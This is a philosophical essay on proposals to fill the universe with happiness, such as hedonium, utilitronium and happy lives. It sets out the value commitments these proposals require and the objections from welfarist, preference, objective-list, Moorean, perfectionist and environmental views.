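# The ethics of optimising the universe for happiness: the value commitments required and the objections to them

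## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Some philosophers have asked what a civilisation ought to do if it could use the matter and energy of a galaxy, or of every galaxy within its reach, however it chose. One answer is that it ought to turn them into as much happiness as possible. This answer grows out of utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. David Pearce (2019) remarks in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that the classical theory began as an ethic for legislators. Legislators mostly deal with people who already exist, but engineers who could use the matter and energy of a star might make new people, new kinds of mind, or perhaps pleasure with hardly any other mental life. Principles that seem sensible for prisons and poor relief can have startling implications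 when applied to those choices.

Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, concedes that the most extreme version of the idea appeals to almost no one. It is still worth analysing because it seems to follow from premises that many people find plausible individually.

### Good outcomes and right acts

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and extrinsic value if its goodness derives from something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives roughly this example: helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. There may be no further reason why their being pleased is good. Whatever ends such a chain of reasons has intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing in complete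 isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. For most things this can only be imagined, but a universe containing pleasure and very little else would come close to meeting the test's conditions.

Axiology is the theory of which outcomes are better or worse. It does not settle what anyone should do. For example, a surgeon may think it better that five patients live than that one does, and still refuse to kill the one for his organs. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, adds that an act is right only if no other act open to the agent would have intrinsically better consequences.

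Utilitarianism combines consequentialism with an account of what makes consequences good. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists three elements besides consequentialism: welfarism, the view that only the welfare of individuals makes an outcome good; impartiality, the view that it does not matter whose welfare it is; and aggregationism, the view that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Classical utilitarians also accept hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic bad. They combine this with the total view, that a population's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it.

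### The lives lost to delay

The best-known attempt to quantify the stakes is a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which asked how many human lives go unlived for each stretch of time in which nobody settles the surrounding stars. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He used an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for the computing power that a very advanced civilisation could draw from one star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second or less for the human brain. He assumed that simulating a person's surroundings well enough to make their experiences indistinguishable from ordinary ones would require little extra computing power.

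The rest is arithmetic. Multiplying 10¹³ stars by 10⁴² gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second, and dividing by 10¹⁷ leaves enough for 10³⁸ human minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom restates this as about 10²⁹ lives per second. (A century has a little over three billion seconds, so exact division gives nearer 3 × 10²⁸. Nothing in his argument turns on a factor of three.)

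This estimate assumes that a computer simulation of a person could itself be a person, so Bostrom adds a version without that assumption. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people with biological bodies, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth. He also mentions Milan Ćirković's much higher figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, derived from the rate at which entropy increases, but does not rely on it because no known technology could use anywhere near all the energy it includes. He leaves out the rest of the universe as well, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have got there first.

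Converting a number of lives into an amount of value requires further assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he regards as a weak assumption about a civilisation able to settle a supercluster. He also assumes that a person's welfare does not count for less merely because many other people are happy too or because it comes later. Given these assumptions, he argues, the conclusion does not depend on hedonism. Someone who thinks that a good life also includes meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty should be just as troubled by the waste. He allows that the assumptions need not hold for every part of the good. If one part were diversity, for example, which a growing population adds to more and more slowly, the argument would still work as long as some other significant part kept adding up.

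Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a minute fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would lose all of it. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. His paper used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but later writers have tended to use it for the loss from never expanding at all, or from expanding badly, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry.

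### Hedonium and utilitronium

Bostrom counted human lives, but a human life is an inefficient way to produce pleasure, because most of what a brain does is something else. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) considers more efficient ways to produce it. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals themselves use. On some accounts of why pleasure matters, designers could also pare the software down to just the features that yield the most pleasure from given hardware.

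Shulman used the name hedonium for matter arranged in this way to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium for matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of energy. He argued that if a civilisation devoted any appreciable share of a galaxy to either, human and animal life would be negligible in a hedonistic utilitarian's total, and even computers built for other purposes would matter orders of magnitude less. Such a utilitarian could estimate how good a galaxy's future would be almost entirely from the expected amounts of hedonium and dolorium and the efficiency of each, which Shulman took by default to be equal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) instead defines hedonium as whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second.

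Nobody knows how to make hedonium, or whether anyone could, but *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests what it might lack. The book imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to produce as much pleasure as its resources allow. It might simulate the brain's reward circuitry but leave out memory, sensory perception, language and the capacity to plan. It might model minds coarsely, skipping the lower-level workings of neurons. It might replace frequently repeated computations with a table of stored answers, or run many minds on largely shared machinery. Each shortcut would be acceptable as long as it preserved pleasure by the machine's own definition.

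The word utilitronium is older and broader than hedonium. *Utilitronium* (LessWrong, 2010), a wiki entry on a discussion site, predates Shulman's post by two years and defines it as fairly uniform matter optimised for maximum utility, whatever the optimiser counts as utility. For a hedonistic utilitarian, that is hedonium. For a preference utilitarian, who thinks people getting what they want is what matters, EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry says it could be matter devoted to satisfying preferences. For an imaginary machine whose only goal is paperclips, it is paperclips. People with more complicated values may have no utilitronium, because they would not consider any uniform arrangement of matter best.

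Pearce uses "utilitronium" in the narrow sense of matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. A "utilitronium shockwave" would convert everything within reach into utilitronium, spreading outwards at close to the speed of light.

### Three proposals

Much of the disagreement about a universe full of happiness comes from people imagining different versions of it. There are at least three proposals.

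(a) The proposal is to fill the universe with hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure. It assumes that the total amount of pleasure is what matters, and that hedonium should therefore replace every other arrangement of matter.

(b) One option is to fill the universe with happy lives, which is the future Bostrom's calculation describes. The inhabitants might be biological or simulated, but each is an individual with a life worth living.

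(c) Spread a varied civilisation whose members are much happier than people today. One version is Pearce's "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which people would still have better and worse moments and respond to both, but at a far higher level of happiness than today. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a more conventional "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and able to choose among many cultures. Proposal (c) would spread something like this to other star systems.

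Bostrom estimates that the resources of one star would support 10¹⁰ people in biological bodies or 10²⁵ simulated people. Suppose, for illustration, that intense pleasure took a thousandth of the processing that a whole human mind takes. The same star could then sustain a thousand times as many simultaneous episodes of pleasure as simulated people, and someone who cared only about total pleasure would consider simulated people a wasteful use of the star. A civilisation that wanted cities, friendships and forests would produce even less pleasure in total.

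Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the main theories of welfare give fairly similar recommendations for helping people today, since money, health and education tend to serve pleasure, preferences and friendship alike. They regard this agreement as an accident of current circumstances. A civilisation able to design its own inhabitants could produce "happiness machines" that are blissful but have no autonomy or growth. Objective list theories hold that knowledge, friendship and the like add to welfare alongside pleasure, so on these theories a universe of such machines might be missing almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a universe of rich and accomplished lives might instead be a tremendous waste.

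### Seven commitments

In the filmed interview *What foundational values need to be in place for an ethical utilitronium shockwave?*, Adam Ford asked Pearce the question in the title. A full case for hedonium depends on at least seven claims, some about value and some about what is possible.

1. Pleasure is the only basic good. A looser version has welfare in place of pleasure and leaves open what welfare consists in. On either version, a wilderness or a work of art that no one ever experienced would add nothing to the value of the universe.

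2. Pleasure counts wherever it occurs, apart from any life it belongs to. A minute of bliss with no memory before it and no plans after it would be worth as much as an equally pleasant minute in somebody's biography.

3. Engineers can produce pleasure and measure it. The systems they build would have to feel something, and the builders would need grounds for believing so. "The most pleasure per unit of energy" also has a definite meaning only if there are amounts of pleasure to compare, so that one design could yield, say, twice as much as another.

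4. The welfare of new beings adds up. Creating a happy being makes the outcome better, although nobody would have missed out if it had never existed, and creating two equally happy beings adds twice as much. Someone with a person-affecting view denies this, holding that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

5. Happiness can outweigh suffering, including the suffering of someone who gets none of the happiness.

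6. Value keeps growing with scale. The thousandth galaxy of happiness adds as much as the first did. The alternative is that value approaches a ceiling, in which case a civilisation might achieve nearly all of it with a small part of what it could reach.

7. It is permissible to bring about the best outcome even at a cost to those who exist. This is a claim about right action, and it does not follow from any ranking of outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about their own way of assigning values to futures: a moral view may rank every outcome and still not always recommend producing the best one. The cost could be total. Human bodies are matter too, and human brains are poor producers of pleasure per kilogram.

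The three proposals draw on these claims very unevenly.

| Commitment | (a) Hedonium | (b) Happy lives | (c) A varied, happier civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pleasure or welfare is the only basic good | Yes, in the pleasure version | No; welfare must be a large part of the good | No; happiness must be one good among others |
| 2. Pleasure counts apart from any life | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Engineers can produce and measure pleasure | Yes | In part | In part |
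| 4. The welfare of new beings adds up | Yes | Yes | Only as a reason to expand |
| 5. Happiness can outweigh suffering | Yes | Yes | Only if some suffering remains |
| 6. Value keeps growing with scale | Yes | Yes | Only as a reason to keep expanding |
| 7. The best outcome is permissible at others' cost | Yes, unless inhabited worlds are exempt | Yes, unless inhabited worlds are exempt | No |

A plan to create biological people doesn't require anyone to settle whether machines can feel. The founders of a new settlement only need to be able to tell whether a life is worth living. If they have to choose between more people and happier people, they must also measure how much happier those people would be, which is harder. A rougher comparison is enough for a varied civilisation, because the aim is for people to be much better off than they are now, and that can be true without a unit of pleasure.

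A case for hedonium depends on weighing happiness against suffering because, although hedonium itself would contain no suffering, making it might cause some. The conversion might hurt existing beings, an error might produce something that suffers, or a rival might produce dolorium. If no amount of happiness could compensate for such suffering, even a small chance of it would be a reason against the project that the happiness created could not outweigh. A varied civilisation is less exposed to this objection. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, someone whose ethical concern is the reduction of suffering, yet on his site HedWeb he urges a future of superhuman bliss, arguing that it would eliminate boredom and disappointment along with everything worse.

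The entries on new beings and on scale concern the word "spread" in proposal (c). Making people happier is an improvement on almost any view if they already exist or will exist anyway. Settling another star for the sake of those who would live there is an improvement only if their welfare adds to the total. How far settlement should then continue depends on how value scales with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to very good use. The same society might already be close to the best possible if value has a low enough ceiling.

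A strict maximiser of happy lives has the same reason as a maximiser of hedonium to take the Earth apart for its materials, despite the harm to those who already exist, because the planet could support more simulated people than biological ones. Sparing the Earth would give up very little. Pearce describes a similar compromise for hedonium, in which the conversion begins outside the region where people live.

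## How hedonism and welfarism judge an outcome

The first of the seven commitments has two versions, one about pleasure and a looser one about welfare. Hedonism and welfarism are answers to different questions, though welfarism can sound like a vague form of hedonism, partly because the classical utilitarians accepted both.

Welfarism is a view about what makes one outcome better than another, and it leaves open what welfare consists in. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself. One can also hold that only pleasure makes a life go well for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* includes both value and well-being among the things an ethical hedonist might make a claim about. Calling the claim about lives "hedonism about welfare" and the claim about value "hedonism" helps keep them distinct.

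People can combine these views in several ways. A classical utilitarian accepts both welfarism and hedonism about welfare. If only welfare makes outcomes good, and only pleasure makes up welfare, then only pleasure makes outcomes good, which is hedonism about value. A welfarist who thinks friendship makes a life go better even when it brings little pleasure would reject hedonism about welfare. A conservationist might accept hedonism about welfare but reject welfarism, because she thinks a forest has value whether or not it benefits anyone. Moore, who proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing in isolation, rejected both hedonism and welfarism.

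### Sen's definition

A widely used definition of welfarism comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, described it as the view that one can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely by how good the utilities in it are. A person's utility here is a number for how well off that person is. If u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on up to uₙ, a welfarist thinks that the goodness of the outcome is some function F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ). Nothing else goes into the function. Two outcomes with the same utilities are therefore equally good, even if people are free in only one of them, or if only one contains a coral reef. Freedom and reefs can still matter to a welfarist, but only by changing the utilities. (Sen himself disputed that utility is the only thing of moral importance, so he was defining a view he opposed.)

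The definition doesn't specify which function to use. Utilitarians use the sum of utilities. Another option is the utility of the worst-off person. People often attribute this criterion to John Rawls, but Sen points out that Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", such as income and basic liberties, and not by utility.

Sen illustrates the difference with a case in which two people share a fixed income. One has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". To use invented numbers, suppose that there are 100 units of income, that the wizard's utility is the square root of his income, and that the disabled person's is half the square root of hers. Giving the wizard 80 and the disabled person 20 produces the largest total utility, about 11.2, of which the wizard has 8.9 and the disabled person 2.2. Someone who cares only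 about the worst-off would give the wizard 20 and the disabled person 80, which leaves each with about 4.5 and lowers the total to about 8.9. Both ways of dividing the income are welfarist, because both depend only on utilities.

Hedonium is an extreme case of Sen's pleasure-wizard. A civilisation that maximised total pleasure would move resources from people to hedonium because hedonium would produce more pleasure from them, just as Sen's utilitarian moves income to the wizard. A welfarist can object to both transfers.

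Philosophers sometimes call welfarism pure if only the amount of welfare each being has counts, and impure if the distribution of welfare also matters. The line is blurry, because Sen's function can be sensitive to inequality, so his definition covers at least some impure welfarists. Caring about distribution gives someone grounds to object if hedonium crowds out people, or if, in a possibility Moorhouse and MacAskill raise, some groups live short and limited biological lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones. But it gives no grounds to object to a universe that contains only identical blissful minds, since all are equally well off.

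Desert is harder to fit into welfarism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from W. D. Ross, who compared two worlds with the same pleasure, the same pain and the same mix of good and bad characters. In the first world the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious have the pain, and in the second this is reversed. Ross thought the first world was better. An impure welfarist can agree, if "distribution" includes who deserves what. But the utilities alone can't support Ross's verdict, because they carry no information about who is virtuous.

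### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers have three main theories of what the utilities measure. On hedonism about welfare, how well someone's life goes depends only on her positive and negative conscious experiences. On the preference-satisfaction view, it depends on whether she gets what she wants. On the objective list view, it also depends on goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

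Suppose an astronomer works on a theory for forty years, enjoys the work, and dies believing that the theory is true. If welfare depends only on experience, her life went equally well whether or not she was right. On the preference-satisfaction view, it went better if she was right, because she wanted to be. An objective list theorist can agree that it went better, but because she then had knowledge. These last two theories can disagree about a hermit who neither wants friends nor would enjoy having them. An objective list theorist may think that his life lacks something. A preference theorist thinks it doesn't, and can fairly ask how friendship could be good for someone who has no interest in it.

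A person may want something that would make her worse off, as when she wants to drink a glass of water that she doesn't know is contaminated. Preference theorists can deal with this by counting only the wants she would have if she knew the relevant facts.

### Good for someone and simply good

"Pleasure is good" can mean that pleasure is good for the one who feels it, or that it makes the universe better. Usually both claims are true if either is, but one can be true without the other.

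Suppose a sadist enjoys watching someone suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hedonist might say that the pleasure has prudential value, because it is good for the sadist, but that it has no moral value and is even morally bad. A hedonist who says this can keep hedonism about welfare but must give up hedonism about value, since they no longer count every pleasure as simply good. They must also give up welfarism, since they accept that the sadist's welfare has risen without making the outcome any better.

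A hedonist about value can also reject welfarism. She thinks that how good an outcome is depends only on the pleasure and pain in it. To get from there to welfarism, she must also assume that every pleasure is good for someone and that only pleasure and pain affect how well anyone's life goes. She might reject the first assumption because she thinks pleasure would improve the universe even if it belonged to no life, supposing that is possible. She might reject the second because she thinks the astronomer's life went better if the theory was true, but that the universe is no better for it.

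Moore's view of goodness shows clearly how hedonism and welfarism can separate. Moore, who was not a hedonist, thought that a thing is either good or not, and that "good for her" does not name another kind of goodness. A hedonist who agreed with him would have no use for the idea of welfare, so she could hardly be a welfarist. She would want pleasure to exist and regard the person who feels it as incidental, whereas a welfarist wants pleasure to exist because it makes someone better off. This makes no difference for most ordinary purposes, but it might make a large one to an engineer who can produce pleasure either in a person or in something that is barely a person.

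### Beauty that nobody sees

Hedonists and welfarists agree that a universe without minds would contain nothing good. Sidgwick made a closely related claim in *Methods of Ethics* when he wrote that nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

Moore replied that he did consider it rational. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks readers to imagine the most beautiful world they can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportions, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or could live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the beauty of the one or hate the foulness of the other. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. If we could produce one of the two, and nothing better than beauty could result from our efforts,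 he thinks we would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

Moore admits that the case is extreme, and that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would come first. But he needs only one imaginable case, because Sidgwick's principle is meant to hold without exception. He also argues that if beauty has some value when nobody sees it, it still adds something to the whole when people do see it, beyond the enjoyment it gives them.

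One reply is that nobody can carry out the thought experiment properly, because imagining the beautiful world involves picturing it, and the picturing may be what seems good. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions for objections of this type, grants that the thing in question has value but says the value is aesthetic, not ethical. Moore would hardly accept this, since he thinks the beauty gives us a duty.

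If Moore is right, his example counts against welfarism as a principle, but it changes very little about what a civilisation should do with a galaxy. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he agrees with Sidgwick up to a point, conceding that the value of beauty merely existing is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of it. He says the most valuable things we can imagine are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Someone who accepted these relative values would therefore build unseen beauty only out of matter that no mind could ever use or visit.

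### Excellence

Sidgwick thought happiness had one serious rival as an ultimate aim, which he called the "Goodness, Perfection, or Excellence of Human Existence". Philosophers who take this to be the aim, or part of it, are called perfectionists.

Some perfectionists are welfarists. They think that excellence is what makes a life go well, so their view is similar to the objective list view. Others think that excellence matters even when it is bad for the person who achieves it. Suppose a composer ruins her health and her marriage to finish a set of string quartets, and gets little joy from them. Someone who agrees that her life went badly for her, but still thinks that the world is better for containing her achievement, rejects welfarism.

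Sidgwick was writing only about human excellence. He remarks that no one seems to want to perfect animals for their own sake, and that the effect of our actions on other "extra-human intelligences" could not yet be a matter for scientific discussion. A civilisation that designs minds can't so easily ignore non-human excellence. If excellence means being a good example of one's own kind, the designers could invent a kind of mind whose whole nature is to feel bliss, and every such mind would be perfect. To avoid this, a perfectionist needs a standard that applies across kinds and ranks writing quartets or proving theorems above feeling bliss for any mind, but it is hard to say where such a standard would come from.

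### Life, ecosystems and leaving things alone

Other proposals don't base value on minds at all. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable cosmos in any way physics allows but can't reason morally, so humans have to tell it what to aim for. Bostrom's answer would be welfare. Baum and Owe also cite Mautner's proposal to use the cosmos for life and Owe's own proposal to use it for ecological flourishing. The genie could also pursue a mixture, such as happiness and biodiversity.

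A planet covered in moss and bacteria illustrates how these aims differ from welfarism. If moss and bacteria feel nothing and want nothing, there is no welfare on the planet according to the hedonist and preference-satisfaction views, so a welfarist of either type would see no gain in creating it. Someone who values life for its own sake would consider it a great improvement on bare rock. Someone who values ecosystems might want more than moss. Baum and Owe suggest that a person who values ecosystems for their complexity, richness and diversity might think it better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert. Some environmental philosophers also value mountains and rivers as parts of ecosystems.

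Some people would also tell the genie to do nothing. According to Baum and Owe, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argues that natural processes have value even where there is no life, because they are the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life on Earth. Others think it is geocentric to impose values from Earth on other planets. Someone persuaded by this would want to protect the cosmos from rapid and radical change by humans, although it will still change on its own.

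Baum and Owe doubt that this argument justifies preserving the whole cosmos. They say that Earth is clearly worth far more than a dead planet. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, so they think it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. This is persuasive up to a point, but a preservationist can reject the last step. If killing the Earth is wrong because it destroys something with a long history, it doesn't follow that replacing a dead planet, which also has a long history, would be an improvement. The comparison also doesn't favour life over welfare, since a welfarist can think that Earth is worth more than a dead planet because it has creatures who can enjoy themselves.

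Beauty is a poor reason to leave the cosmos alone. Baum and Owe note that if the appearance of extraterrestrial landscapes is what matters, the genie could probably improve it greatly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Environmentalists hold this view because they value what is already there, but an orthodox welfarist who gives suffering enormous weight could also hold it, perhaps only because they worry about the suffering settlers would bring.

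### Four futures

Suppose that a civilisation can spend the resources of one star in one of four ways.

- **Bliss.** It makes minds that feel intense pleasure. They do not think, remember or want anything.
- **Easy wants.** It makes simple agents, each with a handful of wants. They get everything they want, but they feel very little.
- **Rich lives.** It makes people with friends, projects and knowledge. They are often happy and sometimes miserable, and get most but not all of what they want.
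- **Empty beauty.** It makes lifeless worlds with magnificent seas and mountains that nobody will ever see.

Here are some invented scores. They assume that all these things can go on a single scale, which is a large assumption.

| Future | Pleasure minus pain | Wants satisfied minus wants frustrated | Knowledge and friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy wants | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
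| Rich lives | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Empty beauty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hedonist looks only at the pleasure column, so she ranks bliss first and rich lives a distant second. A hedonist about value and a welfarist who is a hedonist about welfare agree on this ranking, because every pleasure in the example belongs to someone.

Her ranking assumes that pleasure is a feeling. Some philosophers think that pleasure is, or at least involves, an attitude towards something. On Chris Heathwood's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it believes that she has it and wants to have it, and any other pleasure consists in wanting something to be so while believing that it is. On this account, the blissful minds have no pleasure if they can't believe or want anything, while the simple agents have a great deal if they know that they are getting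 what they want. A hedonist who accepted this account would have to change the figures in the pleasure column so much that she would probably rank the futures as a preference theorist does.

The preference theorist ranks easy wants first and rich lives second, with bliss and empty beauty tied at zero. The tie is surprising because the minds in the bliss future feel wonderful, but they never wanted to, so on this theory they are no better off than rocks. Preference theorists might also dislike ranking easy wants first, since the designers secure that ranking by choosing what the agents want. In the extreme, they could make beings who want only that seven be a prime number. A preference theorist can avoid this result by denying that creating a want and then satisfying it is any gain, so that only frustrated wants count. But then rich lives come last, because they are the only future in which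 anyone fails to get something they want.

The objective list view gives no ranking until someone decides how the goods on the list combine. If they add up, bliss scores 1,000 and rich lives score 600, so a list theorist has to choose bliss. He could avoid this by giving friendship more weight, but the problem is general. When goods add up, and each takes the same resources to produce however much already exists, the best use of a fixed amount of resources is to produce only the good that yields the most value per unit of resources. If that good is pleasure, the result is hedonium, and if it is knowledge, the result might be a star's worth of tiny minds that each know a theorem. To favour a mixture, the list theorist has to say that the value of each good depends on the others, or that each good adds less value as it accumulates. A crude way of doing this is to multiply pleasure by knowledge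 and friendship, which gives rich lives a score of 50,000 and everything else zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest something similar for whole futures, whose value they treat as a product of many factors.

The non-welfarists also mostly choose rich lives, but for different reasons. Moore prized company and the enjoyment of beauty, which he would find only in the rich lives. He gives a little value to beauty that no one experiences. He doubts that the emotion in aesthetic appreciation would have much value by itself, which suggests that he would have seen little value in bliss that is not a response to anything. The ranking below for life and ecosystems assumes that the people in the rich lives are biological and bring other living things with them, while the blissful minds and simple agents run on computers.

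| View | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Hedonism, if pleasure is a feeling | Bliss; rich lives; easy wants; empty beauty |
| Hedonism, on Heathwood's account of pleasure | Easy wants; rich lives; bliss and empty beauty tied |
| Preference satisfaction | Easy wants; rich lives; bliss and empty beauty tied |
| Preference satisfaction, if only frustration counts | Bliss, easy wants and empty beauty tied; rich lives |
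| Objective list, goods added | Bliss; rich lives; easy wants; empty beauty |
| Objective list, goods multiplied | Rich lives; the other three tied |
| Moore | Rich lives; the other three far behind, in an unclear order |
| Perfectionism | Rich lives; the other three roughly tied |
| Life or ecosystems for their own sake | Rich lives; the other three roughly tied |
| Leaving the cosmos alone | None of them, unless the empty beauty was there already |

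An impure welfarist who cares about equality would start from one of the rankings by welfare and then judge the rich-lives future less favourably, because it is the only one in which some people are better off than others.

Rich lives come first or second on eight of the ten rows, but that doesn't show that they are a sensible compromise, because rankings leave out the size of the gaps. For the hedonist, rich lives come second with a tenth of the pleasure of hedonium, and they would have a thousandth if hedonium were a thousand times as efficient as ordinary happy people.

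### Happiness machines

People who disagree about what welfare is can still run a charity together. If they can treat either fifty or a hundred people for malaria, treating a hundred is better on every theory of welfare, because it means less pain, fewer frustrated plans and more people well enough to see their friends. The theories agree here because the charity doesn't choose what kind of mind it helps. Its patients already have wants, attachments and a capacity for enjoyment, and good health serves all of these.

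A designer can set pleasure separately from goods such as memory and friendship. If the designer is trying to maximise only pleasure, those other goods will tend to disappear, since the hardware that runs a memory or a friendship could be producing more pleasure instead. The result would be what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines". An objective list theorist would think it a mistake to fill the universe with these rather than with rich lives, and a hedonist would think the opposite.

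Asking the inhabitants would not reveal which of these was the mistake. The happiness machines would not complain, and people with rich lives would mostly be glad to have such lives and would not notice that something else could have felt far more pleasure in their place. Past moral catastrophes had victims who were suffering, even if the victims did not always see that the arrangement was wrong. Here everyone could be doing well by their own standards, and the only loss would be what the resources could otherwise have been used for.

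The designers might get some of the theories to agree again by giving each happiness machine a single want, to feel exactly as it does, and the awareness that it has what it wants. This would take more hardware than bare bliss, though perhaps not much more. A hedonist would then get nearly as much pleasure as before, even on Heathwood's account of what pleasure is, and a preference theorist would have no frustrated wants to object to. Knowledge and friendship would be harder to add without using much more hardware, because they need memory, a world to know about and other people. Whether they are worth the extra hardware depends on whether they are good in themselves or only because of how they make us feel.

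## Whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself

Most people think that friendship and knowledge are good for their own sake, so a hedonist has to explain why they are wrong. Two recent attempts to explain this start from what pleasure feels like.

### Learning what goodness is

In a 2016 book, the philosopher Sharon Rawlette set out a view she calls analytic hedonism, where "analytic" means true by definition. Her argument goes roughly as follows.

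1. We get our idea of intrinsic goodness from the way pleasant experiences feel, and our idea of intrinsic badness from the way unpleasant ones feel.
2. So "intrinsically good" means having that pleasant quality.
3. Only experiences can have it.
4. Therefore only pleasant experiences are intrinsically good.

To support the first step, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. The scientist can write down the colours and smells, but she can describe two other qualities only by calling one "good" and the other "bad". Rawlette thinks that someone who had never felt either quality might still seek some things and avoid others, but would have no idea what it is for something to be worth having for its own sake.

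Some philosophers reply that pain is bad only because we want it to stop. Patients on morphine sometimes say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. These philosophers think the patients have lost an urge to avoid the sensation, whereas Rawlette thinks they have lost a feeling of badness. She cites the doctor Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients noticed the warnings but went on injuring themselves. When Brand tried a device that hurt them somewhere they still had feeling, they switched it off. This is some evidence that a warning has to hurt to motivate people, but it doesn't show that hurting is what "bad" means.

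Moore argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because it always makes sense to ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, but holds that it is bad all things considered, because a disposition to enjoy torture is disastrous for everyone else. She thinks nobody can coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

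Rawlette may be right about that, but it shows only that pleasure is one good thing. The second step is the most open to attack. If "intrinsically good" meant "pleasant", anyone who said that friendship is good in itself, apart from any pleasure, would be contradicting himself. Moore and Ross may have been mistaken about what is good, but they don't seem to have misunderstood the word. A concept can also apply to more than the experiences that taught it to us. Children learn what heat is from baths and radiators, and later learn that the centre of the Sun is hot, though nobody has felt it. Rawlette needs a reason to think that the concept of goodness can't extend beyond pleasure in the same way.

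### Trusting introspection

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu relies less on the meaning of words and more on how people form their moral beliefs. His main argument has three premises.

1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. If 954 of every 1,000 are true, we should give the next one a probability of 95.4 per cent, other things being equal.
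2. Introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable, unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He supports the third premise by pointing to how much moral disagreement there has been in history. Many societies have thought it right to wipe out their neighbours, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must produce many false ones. He adds that evolution shaped our moral thinking to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if this also made our moral beliefs true.

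Sinhababu thinks these doubts don't apply to introspection because it has a good record on other matters, such as showing us that sounds have volume. Galileo's contemporaries could trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it was accurate about distant things on Earth, and Sinhababu thinks we can trust introspection about pleasure for the same reason.

The weakest premise is the claim about introspection. Introspection has a good record of describing experiences, but a critic can agree that it reveals that pleasure feels good and still ask how it reveals that pleasure is good. Sinhababu answers with another argument, that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. He says good events are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings. By "should" he means that the feeling would be accurate, and he thinks a feeling can be accurate for everyone only by resembling its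 object, as "vroom vroom" resembles the noise of a car. Only a pleasure resembles a pleasure. If a critic objects that other things are good too, Sinhababu replies that such beliefs come from unreliable sources, which is the third premise of his main argument. Each argument therefore depends on the other at the point where critics are most likely to attack it, so someone who doubts both has little reason to accept either.

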